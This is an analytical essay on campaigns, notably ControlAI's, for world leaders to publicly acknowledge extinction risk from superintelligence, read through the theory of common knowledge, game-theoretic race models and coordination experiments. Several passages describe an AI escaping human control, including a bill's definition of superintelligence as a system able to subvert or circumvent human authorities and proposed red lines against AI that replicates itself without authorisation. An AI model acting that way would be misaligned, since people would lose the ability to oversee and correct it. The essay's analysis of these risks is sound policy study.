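# Building common knowledge of AI risk through public statements by world leaders

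## What is being proposed, and what is common knowledge?

Campaigners, scientists and some governments want heads of state and government to say publicly that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They expect such statements to make international limits on the technology easier to agree on. One of the plainest versions comes from ControlAI, a non-profit lobbying lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. It proposes that politicians commit, individually and jointly, to treat superintelligent AI "as a catastrophic and extinction threat". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The proposal is undated, but ControlAI describes the 2024 national elections as a good moment for candidates to take it up, so it must date from that year or slightly earlier.

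ControlAI wants many states to acknowledge the risks of superintelligence together, to help governments work out how to coordinate against them. Advocates of regulation often hear that if Western governments impose stricter safety rules, their companies will fall behind competitors in more authoritarian countries and national security will suffer. ControlAI replies that the risk needs a collective response. It welcomes existing statements about AI in general by leaders, summits and groups of researchers, and asks for an explicit commitment about superintelligence.

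It lists five practical routes. Heads of state and technology ministers would include a clear statement of this kind in their next public speech. Candidates for office would put the commitment in their manifestos. Sherpas, the officials who negotiate summit texts for a leader, would press for the same language in the next communiqué, the agreed text that governments publish at the end of an international meeting. ControlAI names the G7, the G20, the IMF and the UN as possible places. Policy officials and political aides would urge their ministers to speak. Citizens and civil society groups would write to their head of state to add pressure.

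These routes would have different results. A manifesto commits a candidate who may lose, and foreign governments may never read it. A minister's speech shows where one government stands. Only a communiqué has several governments endorse the same words, after a negotiation in which each has seen the others accept them. The sherpas who negotiate communiqués therefore matter more for the purpose ControlAI describes than their fourth place on the list suggests.

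ControlAI also wants governments to treat superintelligence as a threat to the security of the whole world, and not just as a problem for each country's own defence or economy. A finance ministry that sees AI as a source of growth will weigh safety rules against investment. A defence ministry that sees it as a matter of national security may conclude that its country has to build superintelligence first. But if an uncontrollable system would endanger everyone wherever someone built it, a lead over rivals doesn't make a country safer, and each state gains as much from restraint abroad as from restraint at home.

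The proposal depends on the claims that leaders' public commitments "carry significant weight in international relations" and that such commitments are a first step towards global common knowledge of the risk. ControlAI cites no study to support either claim, and no earlier statement that changed what a state did. One claim could also be true without the other. A leader can make a weighty promise to another leader in private, and the rest of the world will know nothing of it. And if a hundred governments sign a text that all of them know to be empty, it is also common knowledge that the text is empty.

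ControlAI also does not say what a government would have to do if it treated superintelligence as an extinction threat. Its founder, Miotti (2023), argued in *Taking control* that voluntary commitments by AI companies are an inappropriate and insufficient response to extinction risk, and called for hard measures such as a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. A leader's declaration is also voluntary. It may be worth more than a company's commitment, but the proposal gives no argument for this.

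### From acknowledgement to prohibition

ControlAI has since shifted its focus from leaders to legislators, and its main demand from acknowledging the risk to banning the technology. In December 2024 it began approaching members of the British parliament, most of whom it had never contacted before. ControlAI (2026) reported that by March 2026 its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, and that about half of the British lawmakers they briefed later supported the campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) puts the number of British signatories at 125 by 5 May 2026. All these figures are ControlAI's own, and they count briefings and signatures rather than changes in policy.

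The order of steps has also changed. In the original proposal, a shared international acknowledgement comes early, and further national and international work builds on it. Under ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, individual countries first adopt their own measures against superintelligence, then build enough consensus and pressure for a treaty.

The first test came in Britain, where ControlAI drafted a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The bill would also require Britain to champion an international ban (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, September 2026). Within days, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied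 that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills introduced by individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave this one little chance of getting much beyond its second reading, due on 13 November 2026.

ControlAI has partly returned to framing the risk as a matter of national security. Its British supporters sign the *Campaign Statement*, which describes superintelligence as a danger to "national and global security". In the Canadian version, protecting Canadians "must be a national security priority", though the signatories also ask Canada to negotiate an international regime with verification. Presumably the national framing works better on legislators. Miotti reconciles it with the global one by arguing that superintelligence threatens every nation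 no matter who develops it. That argument has to persuade Beijing as well as London and Washington, but ControlAI tells volunteers in *How to Help* that it does no direct advocacy in China.

The idea of common knowledge has remained through these changes. In the comments on the March 2026 report, someone replying for ControlAI wrote that a big part of "our approach" is to build common knowledge of extinction risk, "so people know that other people know about this risk". This is close to the technical meaning of the term, but weaker.

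### Mutual and common knowledge

In everyday English, common knowledge is whatever most people have heard. Philosophers and economists use the term more strictly and distinguish it from mutual knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact but may not know that the others know it. For example, if a manager emails ten employees that the office will close at noon on Friday but hides the list of recipients, all ten know about the closure, but none of them can tell who else received the email.

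Then the manager repeats the news at a staff meeting with all ten in the room. Ana hears it, sees Ben hear it, and sees that Ben has noticed her hearing it. The staff learn nothing new about Friday, only about what the others know. The closing time is now common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). He argued that people can have it without thinking an endless series of thoughts about one another's thoughts. On his account, it arises from a publicly observable state of affairs, such as the manager's announcement, that gives everyone reason to believe the fact in question and reason to believe that everyone else has observed that state of affairs too. If people also assume that others reason roughly as they do, all the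 higher levels follow from the situation, and no one has to work through them.

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the idea a mathematical definition in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976). If E is a fact and K(E) means that everyone in the group knows E, then mutual knowledge requires only K(E), while common knowledge requires K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and so on without end. Aumann's own definition starts from what each person can tell apart. Two possible worlds are linked if at least one person could not tell which of them is real. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every world reachable from the real one through any number of links.

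The email fails this test. Ana cannot rule out a second world, in which her copy arrived and Ben's did not. In that world, Ben cannot rule out a third, in which the manager sent no email and the office keeps its normal hours. Two links therefore lead from the real world to one where the fact is false. The staff meeting removes the first link, because Ana saw Ben in the room.

Governments could be like the ten employees before the meeting. Each may have a private assessment from its own scientists or intelligence services that advanced AI is dangerous, but be unable to tell how seriously other governments take theirs. ControlAI hopes a joint public statement would do what the staff meeting did. According to game theorists, this could change behaviour even if no government learns anything new about AI, because some actions make sense to each party only if it expects the others to join in.

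The comparison is imperfect because an office's closing time is a plain fact, while the danger of superintelligence is in dispute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges that experts differ, but notes that many put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%. Something must be known before it can be common knowledge. A speech or communiqué can make it common knowledge that certain leaders said certain words, but this does not settle whether they believe those words or whether the words are true. ControlAI conflates what leaders say, what they believe and what is true when it speaks of common knowledge "that this issue is a global security risk". It would be easier to defend a more modest aim, in which each government knows that the others have publicly taken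 the same position, and knows that the others know it has done so too.

### The risks that leaders would acknowledge

Campaigners' texts mix several dangers, and a leader can mention one without acknowledging the others. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to do serious harm, such as designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Extinction means that no humans survive, and either misuse or loss of control might lead to it.

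Proposals also differ in how they define superintelligence. *An International Agreement* defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. ControlAI's bill defines it by its effect, as a system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. Under the bill's definition, a leader who calls superintelligence dangerous concedes almost nothing, because danger is part of what the word means. Two leaders could endorse the same sentence about superintelligence and still disagree about whether any system that companies are building, or could soon build, would qualify.

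### Statements by people who do not speak for a state

Scientists, company heads and former politicians have already made joint statements about AI risk, and at least one was explicitly meant to create common knowledge. The *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, declares in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It dates from May 2023, according to ControlAI's public collection of remarks on the subject. The Center explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, so it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and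 Google DeepMind, and Chinese researchers such as Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang. Anyone who signed could see who else had signed, and knew that the others could see it too.

There is some evidence that this worked, at least among people who follow the debate. ControlAI's British campaign statement opens by reporting what the scientists and company heads had said, in nearly the same words, and more than a hundred parliamentarians have signed it. Others could now cite the sentence without arguing for it again. The claim also grew stronger as it was repeated. The signatories of 2023 asked for priority alongside nuclear war, but their sentence did not compare the size of the dangers. According to the Canadian statement and the home page of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* campaign, experts have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war".

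The Global Call for AI Red Lines came two years later and asked for more. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at a high-level meeting of the United Nations. Its signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. Possible examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and building systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. The organisers leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. Their launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 individual signatories, including nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign later reported more than 300, including eleven former heads of state or ministers.

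The organisers report that they held six workshops in five countries within six months of the launch, and that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, came up "independently" at every one. Because the same campaign convened all six workshops, this is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The organisers hope the next step will be either a UN General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers of willing states that opens treaty negotiations, neither of which the campaign's former presidents and laureates can issue themselves.

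Former leaders also signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration from The Elders, a group of retired statesmen and stateswomen. Five former presidents and prime ministers, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Helen Clark of New Zealand, published it on 27 March 2026 with eleven scientists and other public figures. One signatory, Philip Thigo, was Kenya's special envoy on technology at the time. The declaration rejects the view that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety, much as ControlAI does in its reply to the argument about falling behind. But it lists different dangers: first premature military use, with biological, chemical and nuclear risks that "could be catastrophic", then surveillance and misinformation, then the electricity and water that data centres consume. It mentions neither extinction nor loss of control.

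The content changes as the signatories come closer to government. Scientists and company heads explicitly named extinction. The wider coalition behind the Red Lines call warned that meaningful human control would become harder to keep, and listed this alongside mass unemployment and disinformation. The former heads of government and their co-signatories mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. Three texts are too few to establish a rule, and the groups had different purposes. But Bengio, Yi Zeng and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed all three, so the difference cannot simply be about who worries about extinction. It looks more like a compromise made to build a broader coalition, and a communiqué has to satisfy an even broader one.

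### What a serving leader can add

An open letter by experts can make it common knowledge that experts are worried, but not that governments are. A government deciding whether to restrain its own companies needs to know whether other governments are worried too. A serving leader's statement is evidence of this because a leader speaks for the state, both legally and politically. Leaders can also act on what they say, for example by instructing a ministry to prepare a position or telling a summit negotiator not to sign a text without a particular paragraph. Mary Robinson and Enrico Letta, former leaders of Ireland and Italy, no longer had these powers when they signed the Red Lines call.

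Members of parliament hold public office, but the British case shows how far they are from speaking for their government. More than a hundred of them had publicly stated their concern, and anyone abroad could read the list. When over 70 asked for the ban, the government refused, and other governments learned more about British policy from that refusal than from all the signatures.

Leaders can also use the same authority to play down the risk. In September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers had publicly warned of extinction, President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI leading to it and that his worry was what would happen if the United States did not win (The Indian Express, *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*). Because he said this publicly, every other government could hear it too. Later that month, leaders at the United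 Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, but insisted that the situation required practical solutions.

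## How could a statement that tells governments nothing new change what they do?

Game theorists have worked out when a leader's public warning can change another government's policy without telling it anything new about AI. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

### A worked example

Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If either races, both bear an expected loss D, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. If only one races, it pulls ahead and gets 4 − D, while its rival falls behind and gets −D. If both race, each gets 1 − D.

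| Payoff to one state | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | −D |
| It races | 4 − D | 1 − D |

Let p be the probability that one state assigns to the other restraining. Restraint is then worth 3p − (1 − p)D on average. Racing is worth p(4 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − D), which simplifies to 3p + 1 − D. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3p − D + pD ≥ 3p + 1 − D, which simplifies to pD ≥ 1.

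Racing always gives a state an advantage worth 1. It causes a loss of D only if the other state would have shown restraint, since otherwise the danger arises anyway. If p is the probability that the other state shows restraint, each state weighs a certain gain of 1 against a probability p of causing itself a loss of D.

If D is below 1, pD cannot reach 1 even when the other state is certain to restrain, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Yet both would get 3 if they restrained and only 1 − D if they raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If D is above 1, a state that is sure the other will restrain prefers to restrain too, because 3 is more than 4 − D. A state that is sure the other will race prefers to race, because 1 − D is more than −D. This is an assurance game, which writers on AI also call a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

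Now suppose both governments privately hold D = 2, but each thinks it 60% likely that the other holds D = 0.5. A government with D = 0.5 races no matter what, so p is at most 0.4 and pD at most 0.8. Both governments therefore race because they have misjudged each other, not AI, and each gets −1 when joint restraint would have given it 3.

Suppose the two leaders then make a joint statement and believe each other, so each government raises to 0.8 its probability that the other believes D = 2. If worried governments hold back, p is 0.8 and pD is 1.6, so holding back is the better choice. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. If each expects even a worried rival to race, p is zero and each is right to race. To hold back, a government must think a worried rival is at least 62.5% likely to do the same, since 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 = 1. A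 declaration that AI is dangerous makes restraint possible, but governments also need a reason to expect it from each other. Leaders could provide one by adding that they will hold back if the others do.

A statement by only one leader may not be enough to prevent a race. If only B's leader speaks, A becomes 80% confident that B is worried. But B has heard nothing from A, so it still thinks A is probably unworried, and it races. A can work this out, so it races too.

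The same numbers apply in the extreme case, where neither government learns anything new about how worried the other is. Suppose each state's spies have established beyond doubt that the other holds D = 2, but each government believes that its rival is still 60% suspicious. Then each expects the other to race, so it races too. When the two leaders speak in public, each government learns only that its rival is not suspicious, but that is enough to make restraint possible.

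A may race even when it is fairly sure that B is worried, because it doubts that B is convinced of A's worry. Say A is 80% sure that B is worried, but only 60% sure that a worried B is convinced that A is worried too. Then p is at most 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, pD is at most 0.96, and A races.

### What the example takes for granted

In the example, the loss is the same whether one state races or both do. If a second racer adds a further loss k, the condition becomes pD + (1 − p)k ≥ 1. When D and k are both above 1, each state restrains itself whatever it expects the other to do, so a statement is unnecessary. The result also depends on the prize for racing alone. If a lone racer got 9 − D instead of 4 − D, D would have to exceed 6 before even a state certain of the other's restraint would restrain itself.

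The model also includes only two governments. Suppose that D = 2, that a government thinks each of its rivals is 80% likely to restrain, independently of the others, and that one racer is enough to endanger everyone. With three rivals, the chance that all of them restrain is 51%, which is just high enough for the government to restrain too. With four, the chance drops to 41%, and the government races.

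The model assumes that the states each choose once, at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. A state would gain less by cheating if they could watch each other and respond, as they can in some of the models discussed below. The model also treats each state as a single actor with one estimate of D, but a worried president may depend on a defence ministry or a legislature that isn't worried.

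The most fragile assumption is that each side believes the statement. A government with D = 0.5 would also gain from making the same speech, because it gets 3.5 if its rival restrains and only 0.5 if both race. Something outside the example must therefore justify the rise from 0.4 to 0.8, such as the political damage to a leader who goes back on a public statement.

### Why private messages may not be enough

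Governments could in principle reassure one another privately, through embassies and hotlines. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows why this might fail even if nobody lies. In the game, two players want to coordinate on the right action, but only one learns which action is right, and their messages sometimes fail to arrive.

His argument also applies to the worked example. Suppose AI is probably manageable (D = 0.5) but may be dangerous (D = 2), and only state A finds out which. If AI is dangerous, A's computer automatically sends B a warning, B's computer automatically sends a receipt, A's computer acknowledges the receipt, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost.

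If B receives no warning, it concludes that AI is almost certainly manageable, and races. If A sends the warning and receives no receipt, either the warning was lost, which has a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and the receipt was lost, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. It is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, that the warning was lost, in which case B races. So p is at most 0.4975 and pD is at most 0.995, and A races even though it knows that AI is dangerous.

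If B received the warning and sent a confirmation but heard nothing back, it faces the same odds. More likely than not, its confirmation never reached A. A would then be in the position just described and would race, so B races too. The same reasoning applies at every further step, so two governments that have exchanged twenty confirmations still race. Rubinstein concluded that players with a long but finite chain of "i knows that j knows" can be in a very different position from players with common knowledge.

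He himself called the example paradoxical, and it is hard to imagine officials with twenty confirmations on their screens behaving this way. Later economists found several ways for the players to coordinate. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) made messages voluntary and had them reduce players' payoffs. They found an equilibrium in which the informed player sends a single message and both act on it. According to *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator who informs both players in the same way can enable coordination with only mutual knowledge, provided messages rarely fail.

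The worked example also shows that the problem is narrow. At D = 2, a state needs even odds to restrain, and the missing receipt leaves it just short of them. At D = 3, it needs only a one-in-three chance, so a single unconfirmed warning would be enough. The paradox therefore applies to moderately worried governments. Very worried ones could coordinate over a hotline, as long as they believed what they heard on it.

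With more than two players, it matters whether they all meet together. *Faulty Communication*, another study of this game, extends Rubinstein's negative result to groups that meet publicly "but not as a plenary group". Governments that discuss AI in overlapping clubs, but never all together, are in roughly this position. In *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, Coles and Shorrer found that it helps if messages tend to reach either everyone or no one. A speech broadcast live around the world comes close to meeting this condition, unlike a round of diplomatic letters.

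### Why near-common knowledge can be enough

Strictly speaking, even a televised summit doesn't create common knowledge, because the other governments can't rule out that a minister missed the broadcast or an interpreter softened a phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* presents weaker, approximate versions of the concept as more plausible when the strict version seems impossible.

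*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduces the best-known weaker version, common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone does so, and so on without end. If p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge. Much as in Lewis's account, a single event can produce the whole series. Monderer and Samet call an event p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief when a p-evident event occurs and everyone who witnesses it would think the fact at least p likely.

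In the worked example, suppose each government also knows the probability the other assigns to its being worried. The joint statement then turns common 0.4-belief that both hold D = 2 into common 0.8-belief. Restraint becomes possible once the level of common belief reaches 1/D, which is 0.5 here. The required level falls as fear rises, from 0.91 at D = 1.1 to 0.1 at D = 10.

This also explains why the electronic mail fails. After twenty messages, each side is certain that AI is dangerous, that the other side knows it, and of many further layers of what each knows about the other's knowledge. But each thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message didn't arrive. However many messages they exchange, confidence drops below a half at some level, so the danger never becomes common 0.5-belief. A joint statement that leaves two governments 80% confident at every level therefore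 serves them better than a private exchange that leaves them certain at nineteen levels and doubtful at the twentieth.

Advocates of public statements therefore need an event that governments rarely doubt the others noticed and took seriously, but they don't need universal agreement or perfect attention. Vague wording makes this harder to achieve. If a communiqué refers to "serious risks", a government that takes this to mean loss of control has to wonder whether its counterparts meant disinformation, and whether they suspect that it meant disinformation too.

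### Why ceremonies are public

The game theorist Michael Chwe applied this reasoning to culture. In *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (1998), he argued that scholars usually interpret rituals by their meaning and should pay as much attention to how public they are. He developed the argument into a book, *Rational Ritual* (2001). The more other people support an authority, the more willing each person is to support it. This makes supporting it an assurance game, and according to Chwe "public rituals, rallies and ceremonies generate the necessary common knowledge".

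*From Weddings to Football the Value of Communal Activities* uses a presidential inauguration as an example. Everyone already knows who won the election, but the ceremony still matters because everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching too. Mailing the text of the oath to each citizen would not have the same effect, because recipients wouldn't know whether others had read it.

Chwe also explains that people who need to coordinate often sit in circles facing inwards because each person can then see whether the others are paying attention. He found that advertisers tend to promote "social" goods, which people want more if others have them, on popular and expensive television programmes. Viewers of these programmes know that millions of others are seeing the advertisement too. If the same number of people saw it across many obscure programmes, they would learn as much about the product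 but know less about how many others had seen the advertisement.

A summit has several of these features. The leaders sit round a table, adopt a text in one another's presence and pose for a photograph that newspapers print in every capital. If seven leaders instead published the same paragraph in their national newspapers, it would be less certain who had noticed. The comparison with an inauguration is limited, because citizens at an inauguration share a language and watch much the same broadcast, while governments may present a summit quite differently at home. A ceremony also helps only people who want to act together if the others will. If some spectators at a rally would rather exploit the crowd than join it, a large turnout shows them how many people they could exploit.

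### Is AI competition an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma?

If states are in a prisoner's dilemma over AI, common knowledge of the danger won't change what they do, because a state does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back. Whether creating common knowledge can work therefore depends on which game they are in, which is disputed.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that states arming for their own protection often threaten others without meaning to, especially when outsiders can't distinguish defensive from offensive weapons. In his account, the type of game can change, and states cooperate more readily if they gain more from joint restraint or less from exploiting others, if being exploited harms them less or a mutual arms race harms them more, and if each expects the other to cooperate.

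Askell, Brundage and Hadfield adapted this list to AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They name five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to something in the worked example. High trust is a high p. Shared upside is the 3 that each gets from joint restraint. Low exposure means a lone restrainer loses little, low advantage means a lone racer gains little, and shared downside means a general race is bad for everyone. They recommend public statements that correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers can safely ignore safety risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. They also want to make it common knowledge that the parties understand what they could gain and lose together, which they think would contribute to trust. They mainly discuss companies, which answer to courts and regulators, whereas states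 have no such authority above them.

Several more recent authors argue that fear of catastrophe makes the race an assurance game. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for the racers themselves that it is more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma. They also argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. If so, a statement has to work by changing what governments expect of one another, as it does in the example above.

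*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates the risk of disaster above which the race becomes an assurance game. Suppose a state that builds superintelligence alone has a probability q of causing a disaster in which everyone loses L, and otherwise wins and gains W. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. Building alone then has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qL, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + L). This threshold is 50% if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race to a rival. One reader objected that winning might be as good as disaster is bad, at least for a ruler who hoped superintelligence would stop him ageing.

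In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar result without taking a position on how large the risk is. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop artificial general intelligence gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less than c, they are in a coordination game. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the game changes from one to the other at c = 1.6.

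Abraham and colleagues conclude in their RAND report that countries will keep accelerating until they have coordination mechanisms "grounded in a common knowledge of the global risks". This is close to ControlAI's position, but the report's mathematics cannot support the conclusion because it assumes that both countries have the same information and perceptions, and so have common knowledge from the start. The report leaves private information and differing perceptions to future work. The worked example fills part of this gap, but it uses only two levels of fear, neither of them measured.

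In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked how bad a loss of control must be before a state prefers a moratorium. They express the harm, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose two equally advanced states compete for a winner-take-all prize, and both are fairly certain how capable a system must be to count as superintelligence. They race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races, because a state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely. With greater uncertainty about the technology, the two thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 2.2.

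A ruler who takes extinction seriously would surely put C above 1.6, so these results support the campaigners' case. But they partly follow from how the model is built. It uses one number to set both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings, so it can't represent a government that expects, as enthusiasts do, to race fast at almost no risk. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

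Roussel and colleagues also describe a case in which shared fear doesn't help. If one state's lead is twice the boost that racing gives, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races until C reaches about 3.9. At C = 3, both might sincerely sign the same warning, and the laggard would still race.

Those who see a prisoner's dilemma mostly stress what happens to the loser. The same philosophy teacher quotes an opponent for whom ["winner takes all, and there is no pause button"]. On this view the victor faces no retaliation, and nobody could enforce a treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace the anarchy between sovereign states with a hierarchy, and how the very possibility could set off an arms race. (The same paper names loss of control as a danger that policymakers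 overlook, which is a reason for restraint.)

In the worked example, fear of domination makes assurance much harder, though it doesn't turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lone restrainer loses a further 10 because its rival subjugates it. With D = 2, a state now restrains only if it is at least 92% sure the other will too, up from 50%. A statement about the dangers of AI does little to calm this fear, because it concerns what AI systems might do rather than how the rival would use them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats the rival's intentions as a separate signalling problem, in which one state tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate the other's sovereignty.

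Tan (2025) makes a more radical objection in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He compares the payoff of deploying artificial general intelligence first with the payoff of letting a rival do so. A catastrophe would harm both sides equally whoever deploys first, so the harm appears in both payoffs and cancels out. Even a terrible catastrophe therefore deters neither side, and governments deploy systems that they expect to do more harm than good. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive.

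The same cancellation occurs in the right-hand column of the table above. If the other state races, D appears in both payoffs, so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of D. Tan's result is therefore what the worked example predicts for p = 0. He makes a similar point about the RAND model, which he says describes the time before a race begins, while his own describes a race already under way. But in his model somebody always deploys, and the players never compare deployment with an outcome in which both hold back. Tan has shown that fear alone doesn't stop a race once each side assumes the other will race, but his model doesn't address whether a joint statement could change that expectation.

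Tan's other argument is more troubling for advocates of such statements. If each government thinks its own safety precautions are better than its rival's, each has an additional incentive to deploy first, equal to the cost of catastrophe multiplied by the difference in perceived safety. For example, if the catastrophe would cost 100, and a government rates its own system 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%, the additional incentive is 10. If the perceived cost doubles, so does the incentive. Two leaders who convince each other that AI could kill everyone might therefore both conclude that they must deploy before a rival they consider less careful.

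*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that players decide only once. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at its own speed. The firms risk a disaster only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The paper compares two strategies, racing and pacing, where pacing means keeping step with safety research. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate risk both are, and at high risk only pacing is. Contrary to Tan, a large danger restrains the players in this model, because a leading firm that pauses makes the world safer for as long as its lead lasts.

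The middle range resembles the assurance game. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm with a small lead would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until its racing rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both paced. The paper is about companies, and suggests only in passing that its results might apply to the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the geopolitical race to include cumulative existential risks, and also finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

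These papers disagree less about logic than about two facts: how large the danger is compared with the prize, and whether both sides can still hold back. None of them measured how large leaders think the danger is, and a state acts on its leader's estimate rather than on the true value. If President Trump meant it when he said he had no concerns about extinction, his D is below 1 and the United States would race whatever others promised. China would then have no reason to restrain itself either, however worried its leaders were, and publicity would only make this clearer. A joint statement could still help if it changed his estimate of the danger, but persuading him is a different and harder task than revealing a fear that governments already share.

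Even in an assurance game, each government must keep expecting the other to cooperate after the summit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm cannot see its rival's newest capabilities until the rival deploys them. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds. Abraham and colleagues likewise argue that the United States and China need ways to verify each other's actions if they are to cooperate. A declaration can raise p to 0.8 on the day the leaders sign it, but if neither side can check what the other's laboratories are doing, each new rumour of a secret project will lower p again.

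## Do people coordinate better on common knowledge in experiments?

According to the theory, a public announcement can change behaviour even if everyone already knows its content. Psychologists have tested this by paying people to play an assurance game. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that paired online players as a butcher and a baker in an imaginary market. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports that there were four experiments with 1,033 people.

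In every condition, the player learned that working together would pay well that day, but the researchers varied what the player knew about the partner's knowledge. In the private condition, a messenger told the player the news, and the player did not know what the partner knew. In one shared condition, the player also knew that the partner had heard the news. In the other, the player knew this and also knew that the partner knew the player had heard it. In the common knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the news to the whole market.

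About 15% of players tried to work together when they had private knowledge, about 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge, according to Thomas's summary in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). Steven Pinker, the psychologist who co-wrote the study, described the same pattern in a 2016 talk. His figures, also rounded, were about 10%, just under half and about 90%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

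The players' response to changing stakes fits the theory less well. In the previous section's worked example, a state needs less confidence in its rival when more is at stake. But Thomas said that only about 15% of players cooperated on private knowledge even when the team varied the payouts or the number of people involved. The players seem to have treated the loudspeaker as a signal to go ahead, without calculating odds. This is encouraging for campaigners, since a public statement might work on leaders who have never heard of game theory, but it also means the experiment doesn't support precise thresholds such as 62.5%.

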